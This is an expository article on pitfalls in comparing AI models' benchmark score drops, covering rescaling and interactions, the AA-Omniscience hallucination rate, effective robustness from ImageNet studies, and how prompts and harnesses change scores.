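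The failures may also be more common in one condition than the other. If the harder, reworded questions make a model reason for longer, it will hit the token limit more often on them, and the drop in its score will look too large.

### A weakened reference condition

Sometimes only the reference score is too low. A researcher might test the original questions with a prompt that someone else tuned on the first vendor's model, and the reworded questions with a new prompt. If the second model does badly with the copied prompt but well enough with the new one, it might score 70% on the original questions instead of 80%, and 65% on the reworded ones. Its drop would then be 5 points instead of 15.

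A reference score that is 10 points too low would completely hide a 10-point drop. Errors of this size occur. Anthropic's published score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond was 10 points above the average of Epoch AI's runs.

When the experiment adds something helpful, a weak reference makes the gap larger instead. Cemri and colleagues also gave their list of failures to coding agents fixing 50 real software bugs. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness went from 64.0% of bugs fixed to 70.7%, and GPT-5 in a harness called SWE-agent went from 50% to 70%. Both agents ended up at about 70%, so nearly all of the difference between their gains of 6.7 and 20 points comes from where they started. Claude Code already checks its own edits, while SWE-agent does so only when prompted, so adding the list also added checking that SWE-agent had lacked. Prompting SWE-agent to reflect in its own words,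 without any list, had already raised its result to 60%. Cemri and colleagues treat the two harnesses as separate case studies and do not compare numbers between them.

### Why the ranking of drops depends on the scale

C lost the fewest points but the largest share of its above-chance score. Psychologists have argued about this kind of reversal for decades, because they also use test scores to study something they can't observe directly.

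Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that a larger drop in recall doesn't necessarily mean faster forgetting. In an imagined experiment, people try to recall two groups of items after 5 or 20 seconds, and the probability of a correct answer falls further for one group than for the other. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored memory to that probability, all of which fitted the same four data points. With two of the curves, memories had faded more in the group with the larger drop in recall. With another, they had faded equally in both groups, and with the remaining one, they had faded less in the group with the larger drop.

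A difference in differences is also called an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain that an interaction is removable if some rescaling of the scores would make it disappear. The rescaling can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, as long as higher scores stay above lower ones. They borrow an example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

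Converting test scores to odds has a similar effect. The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A fall from 90% to 80% lowers the odds from 9 to 4, and a fall from 60% to 40% lowers them from 1.5 to about 0.67. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, but both divide the odds by 2.25.

There is a reason to take odds seriously. A common model in educational testing, the Rasch model, assumes that making a question harder by a fixed amount divides everyone's odds of answering it by the same factor. If all the questions on a test were equally hard and the rewording divided every model's odds by 2.25, the drops would look like this (with no guessing):

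| Reference score | Harder score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 60% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| 40% | 22.9% | 17.1 points |
| 20% | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 2.3% | 2.7 points |

The models at 90% and 20% drop by the same amount, and the model at 60% drops by twice as much. Someone who didn't know how the numbers arose might look for something special about the model in the middle. Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floor and ceiling effects as symptoms of this more general problem, which can mislead even when all the scores are near the middle of the range.

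Odds don't settle the matter for A, B and C, because there is more than one reasonable way to use them.

| Measure | A | B | C | Least affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 18 | 8 | 5 | C |
| Share of above-chance score lost | 26.9% | 24.2% | 38.5% | B |
| Odds divided by | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | C |
| Odds divided by, after correcting for guessing | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | B |

A is the most affected by rewording on three of the four measures and never the least affected, so it would be wrong to call A the robust model instead of C. A is the best model in both conditions, but it may also be quite sensitive to rewording.

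### Which patterns survive

Some comparisons between drops come out the same on every scale, but the one between A and B depends on the scale. Each drop covers a range from the harder score up to the reference score, which is 74 to 92 for A and 50 to 58 for B. These ranges don't overlap, so a scale that stretched the fifties far enough would give B the larger drop.

Now take one model that falls from 80% to 60% and another that falls from 75% to 65%. The second model's range lies entirely inside the first's. No rescaling can make a part longer than the whole, so the first model has the larger drop on every scale. The first model also leads on the original questions but trails on the reworded ones. Only this crossing pattern puts one range strictly inside the other. If the ranges merely overlap, as with falls from 80% to 60% and from 70% to 55%, each contains a part that the other lacks, and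 rescaling can make either drop the larger one.

A pattern also crosses when one model's score falls and the other's rises. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety and raised Llama 4's. Measuring safety on a different scale would not change the direction of either effect.

In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia Marques et al. (2014) state the rule that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. In the earlier example of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, the two models' drops add up to 17.8 points, and Qwen's leads in the two conditions add up to 96.8. The difference between the drops, 11.4 points, is the smallest of the three numbers, so it is removable and can't show on its own that rewording affected Qwen's underlying ability more.

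A model that shows no drop is a borderline case. A drop of zero is zero on every scale, so in theory the model still differs from one that does drop, whichever scale is used. In practice, someone has to establish that the drop really is zero, and Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on scores near chance or the ceiling for this, because small differences are hard to detect there.

They also checked whether researchers knew about the problem. They showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, a graph in which young adults' recall fell further than old adults' over time, or a similar graph with a different story. They then asked whether the underlying ability had fallen further too. Only four noticed that the interaction was removable. None of the 14 popular statistics textbooks they examined mentioned the issue. They classed four of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions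 in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

Wagenmakers and colleagues accept that drops in benchmark scores can be compared in percentage points, without rescaling, as long as the conclusion is about the scores themselves. The comparison becomes a problem when "C lost fewer points" is taken to mean "C is more robust", because that is a claim about the model.

Which scale to use can depend on the decision, as Rohrer and Arslan show in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* with simulated data on 10,000 employees. In the simulation, a mentoring programme cut the share of remote workers who quit from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the share of on-site workers who quit from 46.0% to 32.1%. The drop was larger for on-site workers (13.9 percentage points, against 3.4 for remote workers), so a company that wants to keep as many people as possible should mentor the on-site staff. But mentoring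 prevented a larger proportion of resignations among remote workers (76%) than among on-site workers (30%). Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting the results on every scale a reader might reasonably use.

Percentage points are also the right scale for some questions about AI models. A company that measured accuracy on tidy test questions may want to know how much that number overstates accuracy on customers' messy ones. The overstatement is 18 points for A and 5 for C, so C's test score is the more accurate forecast, but the company should still buy A.

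### Rates with a moving denominator

A rate can mislead in a similar way when the model's own performance changes the denominator. A prominent example is the "hallucination rate" from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of the vendors. The rate comes from a benchmark of factual questions that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. They argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and they wanted one that penalises wrong guesses.

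Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Those include wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model declined. Right answers don't enter the calculation. Here are two invented models, with no partial answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stronger model** | 60% | 24% | 16% | 24 / 40 = 60% |
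| **Weaker model** | 20% | 32% | 48% | 32 / 80 = 40% |

The weaker model has the lower hallucination rate, although it gives 8 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Its denominator is twice as large because it gets fewer questions right. If the stronger model improved to 80% right and 14% wrong, its rate would rise to 70%.

The rate is useful for measuring how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, and the weaker model guesses less often. But a user who reads "hallucination rate" probably wants to know how often an answer will be false, which is the number of false answers divided by the number of answers the model gave. By that measure, 29% of the stronger model's answers are wrong, compared with 62% of the weaker model's.

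In December 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort as having the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable must have got roughly 12% of the questions wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which for Fable is 12 out of 21, or about 57%.

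The low rates at the top of the list reflect real caution. A rate of 8% means that LFM3-1.7B gave at most 8 wrong answers per 100 questions, fewer than Fable. But a model that declined every question would beat them all with a rate of zero, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the accuracy. On the benchmark's previous set of questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

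The two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 removed saturated questions. Most models' net scores fell as a result, though the models hadn't changed. The hallucination rate should have moved much less. Removing a question that a model answers correctly lowers the model's accuracy but not its hallucination rate, which doesn't count correct answers.

### When a small drop is a real advantage

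Suppose a fourth model, D, falls from 92% to 85% on the test where A fell from 92% to 74%. Both models start at 92%, so a low reference score can't explain D's smaller drop. D's drop also lies within the range of A's, so it is smaller on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Apart from chance and differences in how the test was run on each model, no comparison of drops can be clearer than this. The comparison is a little less clear when both models start at 99%, because a test that easy may hide a large difference in ability.

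Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest matching starting performance. To compare forgetting in young and old people, a researcher can first find out how much study time each person needs to recall half of a list, and then vary the delay before the recall test. Model evaluators can't always match starting scores. One alternative is effective robustness, which compares a model's score on a harder test with the score predicted from its performance on a reference test.

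A smaller drop from a higher reference score is also a good result, because the score in the harder condition must then be higher as well. A model that goes from 99% to 95% does better in both conditions than one that goes from 92% to 86%, so someone choosing between them doesn't need to know which is less sensitive to the change. The answer to that depends on the scale. The first model's drop is smaller in points (4 against 6), but its odds fall by a factor of 5.2, against 1.9 for the second.

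A lower hallucination rate can also come from better performance. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the older set of questions, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was also 4 points higher. The number of wrong answers is the hallucination rate multiplied by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Both were lower for Astra, so it must have given at least 40% fewer wrong answers than Sol.

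## Comparing drops between models of unequal strength

Models from different vendors rarely start from the same score, but an evaluator can still compare each model's drop with the usual drop for models of similar strength. Researchers who study image classifiers developed most of the methods for this, because they had hundreds of published models that anyone could run.

### The ImageNet retest

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a model names the main object in a photograph. By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models against the same test photos for almost a decade, which raised the worry that the models had adapted to those particular photos. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then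 tested a decade's worth of models on both the old and new images. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
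| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |

The newer models' accuracy dropped less than the older models' did. If the models had adapted to the old images, the newer ones should have dropped more, because they came after more rounds of tuning. On CIFAR-10, a model's accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.69 times its original accuracy, minus 72.7 points, so each extra point of original accuracy reduced the expected drop by about 0.69 points. On ImageNet, the slope was 1.11, so each extra point reduced the expected drop by 0.11 points. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that the more accurate models lost less accuracy on them.

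A small drop was usually a sign of strength in these experiments, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had a small drop on reworded questions and a score of 29%. The Fisher-vector model is more like DeepSeek-R1, since it dropped less than AlexNet although it was 21 points weaker. By the ImageNet formula, it should have scored 18.8% on the new photos, but it scored 24.1%. The formula is a straight line, which exaggerates the drops of very weak models because they have less room to fall.

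### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues turned this pattern into a measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They imagined one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model does slightly better on the harder test, but they wanted a measure by which the first would be more robust, because it loses 5 points instead of 14.

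They began by fitting a trend to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, which nobody had specially trained for robustness. For a model with accuracy x on the standard test, the trend β(x) gives the accuracy to expect on the harder one. The effective robustness of a model f is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy on the harder test:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the harder test. A model exactly on the trend has an effective robustness of zero.

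The trend is a straight line once both accuracies are on a log-odds scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)):

logit(β(x)) = w × logit(x) + b

The regression gives the values of w and b. For the new ImageNet photos that Recht and colleagues collected, the line fit almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00.

Suppose a trend fitted to many language models predicts that a model scoring 90% on the original questions will score 80% on reworded ones, and that a model scoring 60% will score 45%. Suppose also that two models with those original scores each drop 12 points.

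| Original questions | Expected after rewording | Actual after rewording | Actual drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 78% | 12 points | −2 |
| 60% | 45% | 48% | 12 points | +3 |

The stronger model fell 2 points further than models of its strength usually do, and the weaker one fell 3 points less. The line through these two predictions has w ≈ 0.89 and b ≈ −0.56. It predicts that a model starting at 75% would fall 14.8 points to 60.2%, and that one starting at 30% would fall 8.8 points to 21.2%. A drop from 30% to 21% would therefore be typical for a model of that strength, even though it is the smallest drop so far.

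The log-odds scale assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Random guessing scores above 0% on a multiple-choice test, so the evaluator should correct the scores for guessing first. Whether a model lies above or below the trend doesn't depend on the scale. But effective robustness is still a difference in percentage points, so comparing +3 in the middle of the range with +1 near the top brings back the rescaling problem.

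### Relative robustness

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure for methods that are supposed to make models more robust. If f is the model before the treatment and f′ is the model after it, relative robustness is the change in accuracy on the harder test:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose a developer applied such a method to the 90% model in the table and got the 60% model. Effective robustness would rise from −2 to +3, but the model would be worse on both kinds of question. Its accuracy on the reworded questions would fall from 78% to 48%, so relative robustness would be −30.

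A positive relative robustness isn't enough either. If more training raised a model's scores on the two tests from 60% and 45% to 90% and 80%, its relative robustness would be +35 points, but its effective robustness would still be zero because it would only have moved along the trend. Taori and colleagues want a robustness method to achieve both kinds of robustness, which few of the models they tested did.

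In adversarial training, developers train a model on images altered to fool it. This often improved either effective robustness or relative robustness, but not both. Taori and colleagues tested such models on video, scoring each on the worst of several nearly identical frames. On one video dataset, the models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but among those built on ResNet-50, a common architecture, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points.

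Relative robustness has no exact equivalent in a comparison between vendors, because Google's model isn't a treated version of OpenAI's. The closest substitute is the gap between the two models on the harder questions. An evaluator who reports that the 60% model has better effective robustness should also report that it trails by 30 points on the reworded questions.

### Different trends for different families

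Effective robustness assumes that one trend fits all the models. That assumption failed for CLIP, a type of image model trained on captioned pictures from the web. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points on the new ImageNet photos, while OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 and followed a separate, higher trend line.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the greater variety of its training images. To test whether captions also explained it, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one model on the photos with the captions and another on the same photos with the usual category labels. The model trained on captions roughly followed the old ImageNet trend, so the captions weren't the reason. Vendors rarely publish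 what they train language models on, so an outsider can't easily tell whether two vendors' models should share a trend.

A family can also look robust because the reference test doesn't suit it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using the same harder test but two different reference tests. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' trend when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' trend when the reference test was made from YFCC. Unfamiliar reference images lowered a model's reference score, which lowered the score expected of it on the harder test, so an ordinary result looked impressive.

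Shi and colleagues solved this by predicting the harder score from both reference tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

The function expit turns log-odds back into an accuracy. The method was tested on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture. On one of the harder tests, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness shrank from 3.9 points to 0.6, so most of their apparent advantage had come from the choice of reference test. The method needs a reference test that matches each model's training data, which is difficult to build for a vendor that keeps its data secret.

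How a benchmark's makers choose questions can also bend the trend. ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 model got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and accuracy climbs steeply for stronger models, so Taori and colleagues fit two lines instead of one. A language benchmark made of questions that one vendor's model failed could have a similar bend.

There are hints of differences between language model families. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the spread between the best and worst accuracy of each of 10 small models under different versions of a prompt. Size predicted the spread poorly. Two Gemma models had spreads of 17.6 and 37.0 points on a set of science questions, among the largest. Two Qwen models had spreads of 2.8 and 9.6 points on a sentiment test. But these spreads are not adjusted for accuracy, and two models are too few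 to establish a trend for a family.

### Matching models by accuracy

An evaluator can avoid fitting a trend by comparing only models with nearly equal reference scores. *Brittlebench* includes such a pair. It alters benchmark questions in ways that shouldn't change the answer, from typos to added quotation marks. The table shows each model's original score, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and its drop under the most harmful alteration in each of four groups.

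| Model | Original score | Typos and other word changes | Padding with symbols or spaces | Added context | Paraphrases | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-8b | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-4b | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
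| Llama3.3-70b | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-8b started within 0.2 points of each other, but padding lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and Qwen's by 16.5. The 95% intervals for these drops, 0.2 to 4.8 and 10.4 to 24.4, don't overlap. Nearly all of Qwen's drop came from quotation marks, since extra spaces had no effect on its score and blank lines lowered it by 1.6 points. The two models differed much less on the other three kinds of alteration, and Qwen's score fell slightly less than Claude's when context was added to the prompt. These results therefore support a claim about quotation marks better than a claim about robustness in general.

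Equal scores in one set-up don't guarantee equal ability, either. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, *Brittlebench* left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer, and Claude got 92% of the unaltered questions right without step-by-step reasoning. That analysis may also have weighted the six benchmarks differently, but Claude may still be considerably stronger than Qwen-8b on these questions.

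The original scores are also needed to interpret Claude's and GPT-5's drops on paraphrased questions. Claude's score fell from 78.6% to 78.3% and GPT-5's from 74.0% to 68.3%, so Claude did better on both versions. However, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more.

Sometimes there is no model of similar strength to compare with. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested how well the internal activations of several models separate true statements from false ones as the statements are changed to look less like familiar text. On the original statements, the larger Llama models scored between 0.94 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, and the smallest scored 0.59. The researchers excluded the smallest model from their analysis of model size because its score could hardly fall any further, which would have made it look robust.

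### Residuals

With enough models, regression can replace pairing. A model's residual is the difference between its actual result and the result predicted from its reference accuracy. Effective robustness is a residual of this kind.

*Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (Kirupakaran, 2026) used residuals to compare 20 image classifiers from seven architecture families. Kirupakaran shrank the test images and recorded the smallest relative size at which each model kept a fixed share of its original accuracy, so a lower number is better. Original accuracy explained 79% of the variation in this size. The fitted line was 1.639 − 1.282 × accuracy, which predicts 0.61 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.74 for one with 70%.

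Adding the architecture family raised the share of variance explained from 79% to 86%, which wasn't statistically significant. But two of the seven families had only one member, so the study could easily have missed real differences between families. Kirupakaran also misread the residuals, interpreting a positive one as greater tolerance when it means that a model needs larger images than its accuracy predicts. By the paper's own definition, Swin-T is the least tolerant model for its accuracy, though Kirupakaran presents it as the most tolerant.

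Adjusting for accuracy can remove an apparent advantage. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers had smaller drops, but once the researchers adjusted for original accuracy, size explained none of the remaining differences in the drops. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared families of language models. After adjustment for each model's baseline, the results did not support a single robustness ranking of the families.

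### Comparing with an untreated counterpart

Training a model for robustness can lower its score on ordinary questions, and a drop measured from that lower score leaves out this loss. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers by comparing their accuracy on ordinary images with that of models without adversarial training.

The 30 ImageNet models in the study averaged 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack. The 26.4-point drop measures the attack's effect, but not how much accuracy the models had already lost in becoming resistant to it. Bunzel estimated that loss separately, and the estimate depended heavily on which counterparts the models were compared with.

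| Counterpart without adversarial training | Average accuracy given up on ImageNet | Average accuracy given up on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best published model | 17.9 points | 29.5 points |
| Median published model | 9.5 points | 24.3 points |
| Same or similar architecture | 8.5 points | 17.5 points |

The last row gives the fairest estimate of the drop caused by adversarial training itself, because the best published model may also differ in architecture, size and training data. Even in that row, 94 of the 184 matches across all the benchmarks used a related architecture, because nobody had published a score for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, the average drop falls from 17.5 points to 14.0 when only exact matches count. One CIFAR-10 model's apparent gain of 0.17 points came from comparing it with a different network.

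Outsiders usually can't compare a closed language model before and after the treatment, because only the vendor has the earlier version. They can compare a new release with the vendor's previous one, but the two may differ in many other ways.

### Is robustness separate from skill?

All these methods are meant to find robustness that accuracy doesn't explain. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is little of it, because models become robust on a task once they master it.

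In one study, researchers tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from IMDB (judging whether film reviews are positive) to GPQA. They took 100 questions from each dataset and ran each question in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two temperatures. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across model-dataset pairs.

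Some of the models' consistency follows from their accuracy, since a model that always gives the right answer is always consistent. But the models were more consistent than accuracy alone would make them. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall at random, would be right in all 24 configurations on only 48% of the questions. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

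The 92.4% figure, however, mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. The models averaged 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, so much of the correlation could just mean that every model is more consistent on easy tasks. Someone comparing vendors needs to know whether two models differ on the same task, and sometimes they do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to produce a 22-point gap. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report this exception but consider such differences modest next to the overall trend.

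They left closed models out of their own experiments because of the cost, but some appear in the results they re-analysed from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43% on its financial questions, with robustness scores of 56% and 57%. That fits the theory, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters got only 4% of the questions right and had the highest robustness score of the 14 models listed, 63%. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies, so a model that fails every time gets a perfect robustness score. Across the 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness is 0.98 on an easier set of questions about Wikipedia tables and about −0.1 on the financial questions. Without the Llama model, the correlation on the financial questions rises to 0.6.

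A model can also be consistent for a trivial reason. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on paraphrased questions. Four of the weakest had identical scores on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%. Most likely, each picked the same option number for every question. Such a model would pass any consistency test that keeps the options in the same order.

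*Brittlebench* takes the opposite position and calls robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior" that average performance can't reveal. Its main measure, the brittleness score, is the share of variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The rest comes from some questions being harder than others. The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two closed ones. The researchers ran each version of a question only once, so ordinary run-to-run variation inflates the scores somewhat. The scores also depend on which alterations they chose.

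Brittleness and consistency can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Here are two invented models that each answer many versions of 100 questions:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in every version | 90 questions | 30 questions |
| Same wrong answer in every version | 0 questions | 40 questions |
| Right in half the versions | 10 questions | 30 questions |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 45% |
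| Consistency | 90% | 70% |
| Brittleness | 53% | 30% |

The stronger model is unstable on 10 questions, a third as many as the weaker model, but its brittleness score is much higher. It gets almost everything else right, so those 10 questions account for most of its small variation. *Brittlebench* suggests that altered wording dominates the variation on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because many models have reached similar levels on it. Neither the number of unstable questions nor the brittleness score measures a drop in average score. If both models get half of their unstable questions right in the original wording and half after rewording, their average scores don't change.

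The part of the dispute about measures can therefore be resolved without either side being wrong about its data. The eight models in the Brittlebench table don't settle the separate question of whether drops in score are related to accuracy. The correlation between original score and average drop is −0.85, which supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, but it shrinks to −0.30 without Llama3.1-8b, the weakest model.

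Two other results in *Brittlebench* are weaker evidence than they seem for treating robustness as separate from accuracy. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but some of those models are only two or three points apart, and one swap between neighbours counts as a change. Lunardi and colleagues found fairly stable rankings under paraphrasing among models whose scores ranged from 24% to 87%. In the other result, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% but cut its drop only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Proportionally, errors fell by 13% and the drop by 15%, so robustness improved about as much as accuracy.

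A test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is better evidence that resistance to padding is a separate trait from skill. Padding cut Qwen-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 53.8% to 49.2%. Qwen started higher and finished lower, so its drop is larger on any scale, and skill on the original problems can't explain the difference. However, the result covers only two models on one benchmark. A formatting failure could also produce a similar collapse, although the researchers saw no obvious corruption and blame unstable reasoning. A more decisive study would keep the task fixed and test many models from several vendors, including closed ones, with enough at each level of accuracy to show how much the drops vary between equally accurate models.

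## How the test setup changes scores

An evaluator can match two models for strength only if both took the same test. Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests, because whoever runs the benchmark also chooses the prompt, the harness, the reasoning effort, the time limit, the hardware and the grading rules. Many of these choices help some models more than others, which changes the gaps between their scores.

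### Prompts and question format

Prompt wording and temperature have small effects on current reasoning models' scores on simple tests. The six-point spread in Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond was about as wide as the variation between repeated runs of a single set-up. Prompts can matter much more on agentic tests, where a model uses tools over many steps.

The question format can also affect scores more than the harness does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, switching otherwise identical test items to an open-ended format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The harness explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score and raised Llama 4's, so a setting can have almost no effect on average and still change which of two models scores higher.

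### How much the harness matters

Published estimates of harness effects range from under a point to nearly 48. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the biggest influence on results on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues cite swings of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. They also note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, found much smaller effects. Averaged over nine models, each harness moved the score by between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points.

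Some of the large estimates are probably noise, because most studies run each combination of model and harness only once. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent), then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. A single run can also produce a convincing false result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

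A harness can also score poorly because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite one that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Their reruns left a few effects that look real, each specific to one pairing of harness and model. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Judging by the logs, the likely cause is how it handled replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, just short of statistical significance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

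Researchers disagree about whether stronger models depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks modelled on everyday work. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 39.2 points higher. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76), although each model-harness combination ran only once.

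*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found the reverse for Anthropic's models on the harder questions. GAIA consists of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Starace compared ReAct, a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, with two more structured harnesses. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 56% with ReAct and 84% with a harness that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, the largest gap in the study. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied by only 6 points.

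The 28-point gap is weak evidence about strong models in general. ReAct had a web browser instead of the structured harnesses' search tool, and it had no text editor, so the gap reflects differences in both the loop and the tools. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off. A software fault on Anthropic's side broke many of Opus's attempts in the structured harnesses. The 28-point figure excludes those attempts, and counting them as wrong halves the gap to 14 points.

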